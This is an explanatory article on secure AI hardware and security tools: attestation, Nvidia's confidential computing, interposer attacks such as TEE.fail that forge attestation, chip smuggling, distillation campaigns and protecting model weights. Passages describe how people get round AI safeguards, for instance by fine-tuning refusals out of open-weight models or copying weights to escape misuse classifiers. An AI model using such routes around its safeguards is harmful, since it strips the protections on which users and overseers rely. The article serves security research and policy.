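# Secure hardware and security tools for preventing misuse of AI systems

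## How AI is misused and what hardware and tools could protect

Secure hardware and security tools are two technical protections against the misuse of artificial intelligence. Secure hardware means features of a chip or its built-in software that stop people copying a model, limit what they can run, or report on what they have run. Security tools are programs that developers use to look for weaknesses in a model and to watch for abuse once customers are using it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) proposed research on both in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. At the time, they knew of no secure processor developed specifically for AI. The American chipmaker Nvidia now sells AI chips with some of these hardware features. Others, such as a tamper-proof meter that counts a chip's calculations, still had no working prototype in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance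 of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms.

Most of the subject concerns model weights and AI chips. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. They are stored as a file, so a copy costs almost nothing and the owner may never notice the copying. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as data-centre GPUs and Google's TPU. They are expensive physical goods, and the advanced ones came from fewer than two dozen factories by a 2023 count that Ansari cites, so they are much easier to count and withhold than weights.

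### Four routes to misuse

The most direct route to misuse is to steal a model's weights. In October 2026 a criminal group twice broke into Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders first took billing data and access credentials, and later that month reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them. For a few customers the exposed data included unfinished model weights, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the company's notice on the Chinese news site DoNews. The group was after tokens that give access to AI models, and does not seem to have targeted the weights. Thieves resell such tokens through underground gateways while the victim pays the computing bill. Some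 unfinished weights are a small loss compared with a leading laboratory's best model, but the intruders got in through stolen credentials and a subcontractor's machines, without needing to attack a chip.

People barred from buying advanced chips can smuggle them. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022. On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against a Chinese national who, prosecutors allege, used front companies to hide that orders for Nvidia-equipped servers came from customers in China, some with ties to the military. The accused allegedly used replicas to pass US inspections after the real servers had left, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes an earlier case, in which federal authorities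 arrested a Californian company owner whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. The other way to get computing power despite a restriction is to rent it, which involves no shipment to inspect. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud company can split the work among several companies or countries.

Most people use models that run on the developer's computers and answer requests over the internet. People can misuse such a model by asking it for help with a fraud or an attack, or by harvesting its answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers to copy its abilities, which can bring much of the benefit of stealing the weights without access to them. In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI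 say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models this way. They say the companies got round geographic restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another pathway when a provider blocked one. They also say Moonshot used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

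Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so misusing one requires neither theft nor trickery. Users can retrain the model to remove the refusals its developer trained in. Ansari cites an estimate that such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. The developer can neither recall the downloaded model nor patch it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight releases. Individual cases of misuse are hard to document because people can alter a downloaded model on a private machine, with no provider involved who might notice.

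These routes need different protections. Chip features can help keep weights secret and can make a smuggled chip less useful. They do little to stop a paying customer from using a served model to get harmful answers, which requires software that tests the model and monitors its traffic. With an altered open-weight model, only the hardware it runs on can still be controlled, and a small model needs little hardware.

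### How a chip can vouch for itself

Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a chip or its board, that starts and controls the chip. Anyone who can replace it can usually switch off any limits it enforces and any protection it gives to secrets. Chipmakers therefore base a chip's security checks on a root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds a secret key and that nobody can rewrite. Nvidia fuses the keys for its H100 accelerator's root of trust into the chip at the factory.

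The checks use digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. When the power comes on, the root of trust checks the maker's signature on the first piece of firmware and doesn't run it if the signature is wrong. That piece checks the next one, and so on until the chip is running. Engineers call this secure boot. It keeps out altered firmware, but it doesn't protect against flaws in firmware that the maker signed.

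A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. A company could load its model weights into a TEE on a rented chip and, if the isolation held, keep the chip's owner from reading them.

An isolated area of a chip can still leak secrets through side channels, which are by-products of computation such as power use and timing. These vary slightly with the data the chip handles, so someone who measures them can sometimes work out a secret without entering the isolated area.

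Physical protection can be tamper-resistant or tamper-evident, and people often confuse the two. Tamper resistance makes interference hard, for example with a sealed enclosure and a circuit that wipes the keys when someone opens it. Tamper evidence only ensures that interference leaves a mark, such as a broken seal. It is usually easier to build than tamper resistance, but it is useful only if someone inspects the hardware and the owner stands to lose something if tampering is found.

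### One attestation, step by step

In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant verifier a signed report proving the chip's identity and what software it is running. For example, a company that wants to run its model on a chip in another firm's data centre could act as the verifier. It would encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to a genuine chip with approved firmware.

Some groundwork happens at the factory. The chip receives a private key, *k*, that should never leave it. The maker puts the matching public key into a certificate and signs the certificate. Anyone who knows the maker's own public key can then tell that the chip's key is genuine. The exchange runs as follows:

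1. The verifier picks a large random number, *r*, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip measures its software. For each piece of firmware it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. Chips commonly do this at start-up, before each piece runs. Call the set of fingerprints *h*.
3. The chip joins the two and signs them with its private key, *s* = Sign*ₖ*(*r* ‖ *h*), where ‖ means "followed by". It sends back *h*, *s* and its certificate.
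4. The verifier checks the maker's signature on the certificate and makes sure that the maker has not revoked it. With the public key in the certificate it checks that *s* is a valid signature on *h* and on the same *r* that it sent a moment ago. Finally it compares *h* with the fingerprints of the firmware it is willing to accept.

If everything matches, the company releases the decryption key. Practical designs also tie the report to an encrypted connection, so that only the chip that sent the report receives the key.

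A successful check shows that the holder of a key certified by the maker produced this report after the verifier sent *r*, since an old report would contain a different number. If the private key *k* has stayed inside the chip and the code that took the fingerprints reported them accurately, then the chip is genuine and started with the listed firmware. An attacker who extracts *k* through a side channel can sign any fingerprints on an ordinary computer, and the report will still pass the check.

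Even an accurate report does not prove that a chip's software is secure or show everything about how the chip is being used. Approved firmware can have bugs, and fingerprints taken at start-up do not show whether someone took over the software later. Unless the system also measures the customer's program, the verifier cannot tell whether the chip is training a model or forecasting the weather. The report does not include the chip's location or the name of the person using it. The verifier also has to trust the maker, which could certify a fake chip or sign bad firmware, by choice or under orders from its government.

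The replica servers in the smuggling case show why a valid signature doesn't prove where a chip is. A dummy with no genuine chip has no certified key, so it couldn't produce a valid signature if an inspector asked it to sign a fresh random number. But a dummy with a network connection could forward the number to the real server in China and return that server's signature.

### Companies, criminals and states

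How much these protections help depends on who is attacking. Ansari ranks attackers by their means and puts companies lowest. A company that wants to avoid a licence fee or a reporting rule mostly looks for logical flaws, such as firmware it can modify because secure boot is weak, monitoring it can evade by rearranging its work, or an error in the code that checks licences. Roots of trust, signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle counter these attacks, and high-end accelerators already have them in some form.

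A well-funded criminal group, working from a country that leaves it alone, can also attack the chip physically. It can measure power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb the voltage at the moment when the chip checks a licence. Equipment sold on the open market is good enough for some of these attacks. Ansari doubts Petrie's proposed off-switch for this reason. Petrie would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, and Ansari thinks this leaves little room for the defences each block would also need against side channels and voltage glitches. The Fireworks intruders needed no such equipment. Criminals seeking profit will choose the cheapest attack, which at present is seldom a physical attack on the chip.

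A state with the chip in its laboratory can open the package, probe the circuits and rewire them with an ion beam. Nvidia designed the H100's security features for clouds in which several customers share the machines, and they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes. Ansari argues that editing thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state, so the more serious danger is a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging that spreads through an entire production run. On this view, imperfect protection is still useful if breaking it costs companies and criminals more than complying would, and if a state that breaks it leaves traces. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material.

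That argument is stronger for limiting use than for protecting secrets. Training a large model on smuggled chips requires defeating the licence check on thousands of them, unless a flaw found on one chip works on all. A thief who wants a model's weights only has to defeat the protections on one machine once, and can then make unlimited copies. Evidence of tampering does little for the owner in that case, because it comes after the weights have been stolen.

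### Where the proposals came from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, already contained many of these ideas. It grew out of a workshop held a year earlier at the University of Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They considered technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They did not expect secrecy to be enough, because determined and well-funded attackers could obtain AI code through espionage. They listed secure hardware and security tools among the practices that AI might borrow from computer security, and posed both as open questions.

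Brundage and colleagues' boldest hardware idea was a chip from which nobody could copy a trained model without first deleting the original. A model could then be moved but not duplicated, so somebody could control how many copies of a dangerous system existed. They thought this might be feasible because AI was moving onto specialised processors, and it is easier to add security features to those than to every computer in the world. However, the rule holds only while every machine that ever receives the weights enforces it. It also fits poorly with how companies now work, since they run one model on thousands of chips at once and keep backups.

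They also proposed access limits built into the hardware, audits of what a chip had done, and a reference design that manufacturers could adopt. They took the idea of tamper-proof chips from cryptography. Such a chip could prevent outsiders from using a system's emissions to infer how it works, and prevent thieves from using a stolen chip to duplicate the AI. An organisation could also commit itself to a rule by building it into a chip that would stop working if anyone tampered with it.

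The tools that Brundage and colleagues wanted were closer to what programmers already used for ordinary software. Some would automatically generate adversarial data, meaning inputs designed to make a model fail, and others would help analyse a model's classification errors. They also wanted tools that would automatically suggest ways to make a model more robust to hostile or unusual inputs, and tools that would automatically detect people who scan a model for vulnerabilities or try to extract it remotely, by querying it and building a copy from the answers. Eight years later, the American agencies' first recommendation against distillation was to detect anomalous prompts, accounts and networks.

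Brundage and colleagues noted that secure processors cost significantly more than insecure ones, and that a manufacturer can undermine the security of its own products in order to spy or sabotage. They asked what measures, if any, could ensure compliance when vendors are spread across countries and also weigh cost, the potential for surveillance and the legal implications of hardware that others can audit, but they had no answer. They also worried that governments might by default try to control AI as they had cryptography, through export rules. Those rules had worked poorly for cryptography, which, like AI, runs on general-purpose hardware and has many legitimate uses. Brundage and colleagues thought it might be better to avoid such controls, or at least to adopt them very cautiously. Four years later, the United States imposed export controls on AI chips.

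## Trusted execution on AI chips and how it has been attacked

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020) examined how AI developers could support claims about their systems with evidence, since published ethics principles are not binding. It returned to secure hardware, which Brundage, Avin and others had discussed two years earlier in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The eighth of its ten recommendations was that industry and academia should develop hardware security features for AI accelerators, or else agree on good practice for using secure hardware, including the isolated areas that ordinary processors already offered.

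Those isolated areas were of limited use for AI because large models run mostly on GPUs. Academics had designed TEEs for GPUs but could not build them. Graviton, a 2018 design, required changes to the part of the GPU that receives commands, and its designers could test it only in emulation because Nvidia's chips are proprietary. Nvidia had authenticated its GPUs' firmware since the V100, and in 2023 it shipped the H100, the first commercial GPU with a TEE. It calls the feature confidential computing and has kept it in the two generations since, Blackwell and Rubin.

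Nvidia has published few technical details about trusted execution on its chips. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the H100's design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the company's own account (the H100 is a Hopper GPU).

### A confidential job from start to finish

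Suppose a company rents a server with one H100 to run a model that answers its customers' questions, and wants to keep the server's owner from reading the model weights or the questions.

The GPU's protection doesn't work alone, so the job starts on the server's main processor, the CPU. The CPU must have its own TEE, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Both can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the company's software runs inside it. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the server never receives, so the data is readable inside the CPU but encrypted in the memory modules beside it.

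Meanwhile the GPU goes through secure boot. A small security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of the processor that manages the GPU, and further checks follow in a chain. Nvidia's driver, which runs in the virtual machine and operates the GPU, then sets up a shared secret with the chip. It does this through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives two parties the same secret number even if others can read their messages. On an H100, the driver and the chip derive 44 keys from this secret, so that different channels and directions of traffic have separate keys.

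The GPU also has a firewall that restricts the server's access to its memory and its control registers, the small storage cells that hold its settings. Normally, a server administrator can read and change both. Gu and colleagues scanned all 4.2 million register positions that the server can address and found that 99.78% returned zero with the protection on. Another 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what each one is for.

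The next step is attestation, in which the CPU and the GPU each sign a report. The CPU's report covers the virtual machine. The GPU signs its report with a key that it derives from the secret fused into the chip and from fingerprints of its firmware. To check the GPU's report, the verifier relies on Nvidia to confirm the chip's identity, supply the fingerprints of good firmware and identify compromised keys. If both reports pass, the company can send the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights, and the GPU will accept programs.

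The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts the weights and questions again with one of the shared keys and places them in an area of unprotected memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and attached devices. The GPU then checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. Both sides count the messages, so an old message sent again fails the check.

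Inside the GPU the data is in plaintext, because the circuits that do the arithmetic cannot work on encrypted numbers. Gu and colleagues describe it as plaintext, and Nertney and Mandakolathur also say the GPU decrypts data before processing it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the data as encrypted in GPU memory, but they were measuring speed and took the security as given. The firewall and the packaging protect the plaintext. The H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no exposed socket where an attacker could plug in a tap.

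The answer travels back the same way. The GPU encrypts it and writes it to a bounce buffer, the virtual machine decrypts it, and the company's software sends it to the customer over an ordinary encrypted internet connection. When the job ends, the GPU wipes its memory and destroys the keys.

| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Server memory of the virtual machine | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
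| PCIe link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, except some control information | Encrypted |
| The GPU's own memory | Plaintext behind a firewall | Plaintext behind a firewall |
| NVLink connections between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Gu and colleagues inspected the shared memory through which the driver sends commands to an H100 GPU. The commands were encrypted, but control information, including queue positions, sequence numbers and other labels, was readable. A server's owner could use this information to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing it. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal how much data was moving.

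None of these leaks exposed a model's weights. But the weights pass through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch encryption keys but could only infer how it used them. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for the largest models, and Nvidia's first software releases allowed only one protected GPU per virtual machine. Some papers published in 2026 still describe that limit, including one by Gu and colleagues. Their test server ran older software that could not combine GPUs, and they note in an appendix that newer releases can.

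Nvidia's documents have conflicted on whether protected jobs can run across several Blackwell GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur described such jobs running across eight GPUs in August 2025, while the release notes for version 580 of Nvidia's driver listed Blackwell for single-GPU use only. But by June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running protected models across eight Blackwell B200 GPUs with encrypted links, using driver version 595.

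Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine and encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the CPU. It leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed, so anyone who tapped those links could read the data. Blackwell encrypts these links too, for up to eight GPUs.

Nvidia's Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack. The company says its Vera Rubin NVL72 forms one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, and runs almost as fast as it would without encryption. AMD is offering a competing rack, Helios, built on open standards, according to VentureBeat.

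In jobs that span several servers, GPUs normally exchange data directly through their network cards, bypassing the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia blocks this on Blackwell when the protection is on, so data has to pass through both servers' CPUs and the slower encrypted path. They did not measure the delay, which would matter most for training a leading model because that takes thousands of chips.

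A standard called TDISP should remove much of this detour by letting a GPU or network card read a virtual machine's memory directly over a link that the hardware encrypts. Blackwell GPUs are designed to support it, but the CPU, firmware and drivers must support it too. Linux added the first parts of this support in February 2026, and Asad and Grunseid's machine still lacked working support in June.

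### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, whose measurements are the most detailed, argue that most operators would do without protection if it halved a server's output. They ran each job twice on the same server with the same disks and model, once with protection on and once with it off, and restarted the machine between runs.

They traced most of the cost on a single GPU to handing over work. Each time the CPU gives the GPU a task, the protection adds about 12 microseconds. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each step can involve many such tasks, so

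extra time per step ≈ number of tasks × 12 microseconds.

In a test with the model Qwen3.5-9B, each step involved about 185 tasks and took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a whole step once and replaying it as a single task. In a synthetic test, that cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Another large loss came from how the serving software copied each new token back to the CPU. The GPU normally keeps working during this copy, but with protection on it had to wait. The standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, produced 34% to 39% less output with protection on when running Qwen3-8B. A patched version running a model nine times as large lost about 1% in the median test. Because the tests used different models, comparing them gives only a rough measure of the patch's effect.

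In systems with several GPUs, encrypting the links between them also used 10% to 18% of the links' bandwidth. Software cannot remove this overhead, but it affects a job less if the job sends less data between GPUs.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested the older H100 on Google Cloud. At a fixed request rate, protection reduced throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B, measured against the unprotected speed as in the other tests. They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, protected figure. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. Under rising load, the larger model reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests with protection and about 40 without it. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

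NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, published in July 2026, advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance on the B300. The company's table shows output falling by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the questions.

| Chips | Model and work | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% less output |
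| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests a second | 17% less output |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| 1 B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard software | 2–3% less output |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | About 1% less output (median); 6.5% at worst |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), long answers | 1.5% less output |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 3% less output |
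| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 14% less output |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% less output |
| 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | Each step takes 13% longer |
| 8 B200s | Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | Each step takes 24% longer |

Model size explains little of the variation in slowdown; software set-up and the length of the answers mattered more. Wang and colleagues saw a bigger slowdown with their larger model, but on the B200 an 8-billion-parameter model slowed far more than one with 120 billion. The larger model's design already prevented computing and copying from overlapping, so the protection slowed it less. For serving a model on well-configured Blackwell chips, the slowdown is now small enough that speed is a weak reason to leave the protection off. The protection slows training more because the GPUs exchange data constantly.

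### Attacks through the memory modules

Since a GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, an attacker can target the CPU instead. Researchers have broken CPU TEEs many times with software attacks. Unmitigated Risk, a blog that keeps a timeline of such attacks, lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw in how AMD's processors checked the signatures on updates to their internal code. The flaw let an attacker load malicious code. The newest attack that Gu and colleagues cite is TELESCOPE, from 2026, which leaks encrypted data from Intel's TDX. Chipmakers generally respond with updates, and a verifier can then refuse machines that have not installed them.

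In October 2025, researchers published physical attacks that no update can fix. All of them used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the CPU and its memory and gives the attacker access to the traffic between them. Server CPUs encrypt this traffic deterministically, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and sometimes work out a secret key from the pattern. Intel's earlier design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but Intel gave up some of its protections when it raised the memory a TEE could cover from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

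Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University developed WireTap. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports that the attack recovered keys from Intel's SGX, an older TEE that isolates single programs, on servers with DDR4 memory. The researchers only observed memory traffic. According to Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*, they needed physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, and they extracted an attestation key in about 45 minutes. With that key, they could pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine SGX machine.

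Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampered with the traffic instead. It worked against both SGX and AMD's SEV, and its interposer cost about $50. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that neither attack relied on a software bug or an exotic laboratory. Neither attack is reported to have forged attestation of GPU jobs. Intel said both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, which predate the ones that support TDX.

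Weeks later, on October 28, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an interposer also worked on DDR5, the memory in newer servers, by attacking recent Intel and AMD processors, including ones with TDX. Earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, and they say a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

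Chuang and colleagues attacked a fully updated Intel machine and extracted the key that SGX and TDX both depend on for attestation. With this key, they could sign any report on any computer. They forged a TDX report with nonsensical fingerprints, and it passed at Intel's highest level of trust. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's processors, even though AMD had added a feature to stop attackers from exploiting patterns in encrypted memory.

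Chuang and colleagues then forged attestation for GPU jobs. They tested dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain company Phala Network for running programs in TDX, and found that they could present the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. They ran a chatbot interface and a programming notebook without TEE protection, and both passed Nvidia's attestation.

The attack used a genuine report from a GPU somewhere else, so it did not require extracting the secret key fused into a GPU. A smuggler could similarly set up a dummy server that forwards an inspector's question to the real one. Normally, attestation of the confidential virtual machine gives assurance that the software inside it talks to the GPU next to it and keeps the shared keys secret. If an attacker can fake that attestation, a company that sends its decryption key to the machine would be giving the attacker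 its model weights.

### What the chipmakers replied

Intel (2025) said TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning Intel does not promise that its products will stop them. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change how its current processors encrypt memory. AMD also considers the attack out of scope and plans no firmware update.

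Nvidia's position is less clear. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed "protection against basic physical attacks", such as interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory, among the goals of confidential computing. They excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". Nvidia encrypts PCIe traffic so that repeated messages look different, but it leaves the protection of the server's memory to Intel and AMD, which exclude this kind of attack. A customer who relied on Nvidia's stated goal would therefore have expected protection that the CPU didn't provide. The TEE.fail attack is also hard to call sophisticated, since it costs less than $1,000 and a hobbyist could carry it out.

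A lasting fix would need new processors whose memory encryption does not produce the same ciphertext each time the same data is written to the same address. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for large memories needs more research. Until then, the remedies depend on knowing where the server is. A customer can accept only processors known to be in a guarded data centre. Intel points to certificates that let a server's owner show which machines it controls. Both remedies require trusting whoever guards the building, which a TEE was meant to make unnecessary.

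### When the adversary owns the server

Trusted execution still gives customers of large cloud companies useful protection. The most likely attackers are intruders who have broken into the host's software, other customers on the same machine, and administrators working remotely. None of them can install an interposer. An employee in the data centre could, but would have to get past guards and colleagues, and the cloud company has a strong commercial reason to prevent it.

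The Fireworks AI break-in went through a cloud provider. If the company's development machines had used confidential computing, access to the host alone should not have been enough to read the weights. Confidential computing would not have helped if the intruders had valid credentials for the virtual machine itself, because a TEE does not protect data from users whom the software inside it accepts.

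A government that relies on a chip in an adversary's hands is in a much weaker position. It might want the chip to prove that it is running only permitted work, or to run a model without revealing the weights. But the adversary has the server in its own building, can take as long as it likes to attack it, and has nobody there who will report the interposer. An extracted key keeps working until Intel learns of the theft and revokes it. The vendors' advice to choose a trustworthy cloud operator does not help when the adversary operates the server.

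Some blockchain networks already let anyone join with their own server, at any location, as long as it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator in BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could extract secret settings and profit by trading ahead of other users without being detected. In the Secret network, every participating machine holds the same master key, and the researchers obtained it by attacking one machine. A model's weights would be exposed in the same way if copies ran on many servers with different owners. After the attack, several such networks began to check whether servers were in known clouds. A government could not easily do that with a rival state's own data centre, so it would need inspectors or sealed enclosures around the hardware.

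Some checks based on AI chips may still be useful despite these attacks. The GPU's key stayed secret, and its memory is much harder to tap than a memory module in a socket. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe it carries a high risk of destroying the chip. A government could therefore trust a report from the GPU itself more than one that depends on the CPU, if it could also rule out that the report was forwarded from another machine. But a state could accept losing some chips while it learns how to probe them, and Nvidia and Gu and colleagues both exclude such attacks from those the protection is meant to withstand.

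Confidential computing can also make misuse harder to control, because a TEE hides a criminal's model from the cloud operator as well as it hides an honest company's. Nvidia switches off the GPU's performance counters in the fully protected mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. Ansari identifies those counters as the cheapest basis for metering how much computing a chip has done. A government that wanted both confidentiality and metering would need a chip that reports the total amount of computing without revealing the details.

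## Protecting model weights from theft and copying

Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them, but a thief can also target the stored file, a backup or an employee with access. Theft can also bypass safeguards that are not part of the weights. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report published on a security blog. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited organisations because it is so good at hacking. It offers Fable 5 more widely because it runs that version behind more misuse classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful requests or answers. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have the same model as Mythos 5, without those classifiers.

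Identity checks, usage logs and account bans also run on the developer's computers, so they would not apply to a stolen copy. Any refusals trained into the model would come with the copy, but the thief could remove them by fine-tuning, as people do with open-weight models. The developer would have no way to cut off the thief's access. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an access key and used Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That worked because the contractors had only a key, and Anthropic could not have revoked their access if they had copied the weights.

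Criminals might sell stolen weights or demand a ransom for them, a rival company could save the cost of training, and a government could use the model for hacking or weapons research. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to stop. As it tightens customer checks and makes distillation more difficult, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards. Attackers are also using better models, and each new data centre adds another place to break into.

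### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They found 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The table uses the definitions as restated in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

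| Level | What a system at this level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions |

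Secure hardware matters more against more capable attackers. A developer can defend against amateurs and most opportunists using ordinary servers, up-to-date software and physical sign-in keys for its staff. It also needs to keep every copy of the weights on a few closely watched machines to defend against organised criminals and insiders. Nevo and colleagues recommended this early on, together with confidential computing. Confidential computing becomes more important at SL4, because state hackers may well take over the software on the host machine.

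SL5 calls for equipment that still needed development when RAND published its report. Nevo and colleagues wanted hardware that runs a model without ever releasing the weights, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and completely isolated networks for training and research. Attackers at this level have expertise years ahead of anything public, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centres. Researchers who worked on the RAND report have since proposed a national sprint to reach SL5, in an essay for IFP, an American think tank.

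Weights are easier to guard than know-how because they form a single digital object, while the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away some of these methods in a short conversation. Even a developer at SL5 could lose its lead this way.

### Where the leading developers stand

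In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it protects its most capable models with a set of safeguards called ASL-3. It designed them to keep the weights from most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. This aim excludes states that can string together previously unknown software flaws, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim falls short of SL3 on this point.

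The August report kept both exclusions. In it, Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet protect its weights from such attackers.

Outside reviewers seem to agree. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The story, summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), relies partly on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders can't see most of the controls. But Anthropic's own reports support the more important finding, that a capable state could probably steal the weights. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper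 that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

### Guarding the keys and the people

The usual way to protect a stored file is to encrypt it and keep the key somewhere safer than the file. A hardware security module (HSM) is a sealed device that holds keys and uses them on request without revealing them. A developer can encrypt the weights with one key, encrypt that key with a master key, and keep the master key in the HSM. Someone who steals the disk or a backup then gets only unreadable data.

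But a chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so the HSM has to unlock the first key for the chip. The developer can configure the HSM to do this only if the chip has just passed remote attestation. The chip then decrypts the weights inside its trusted execution environment. Like any use of confidential computing, this is much weaker against an attacker with physical access to the server.

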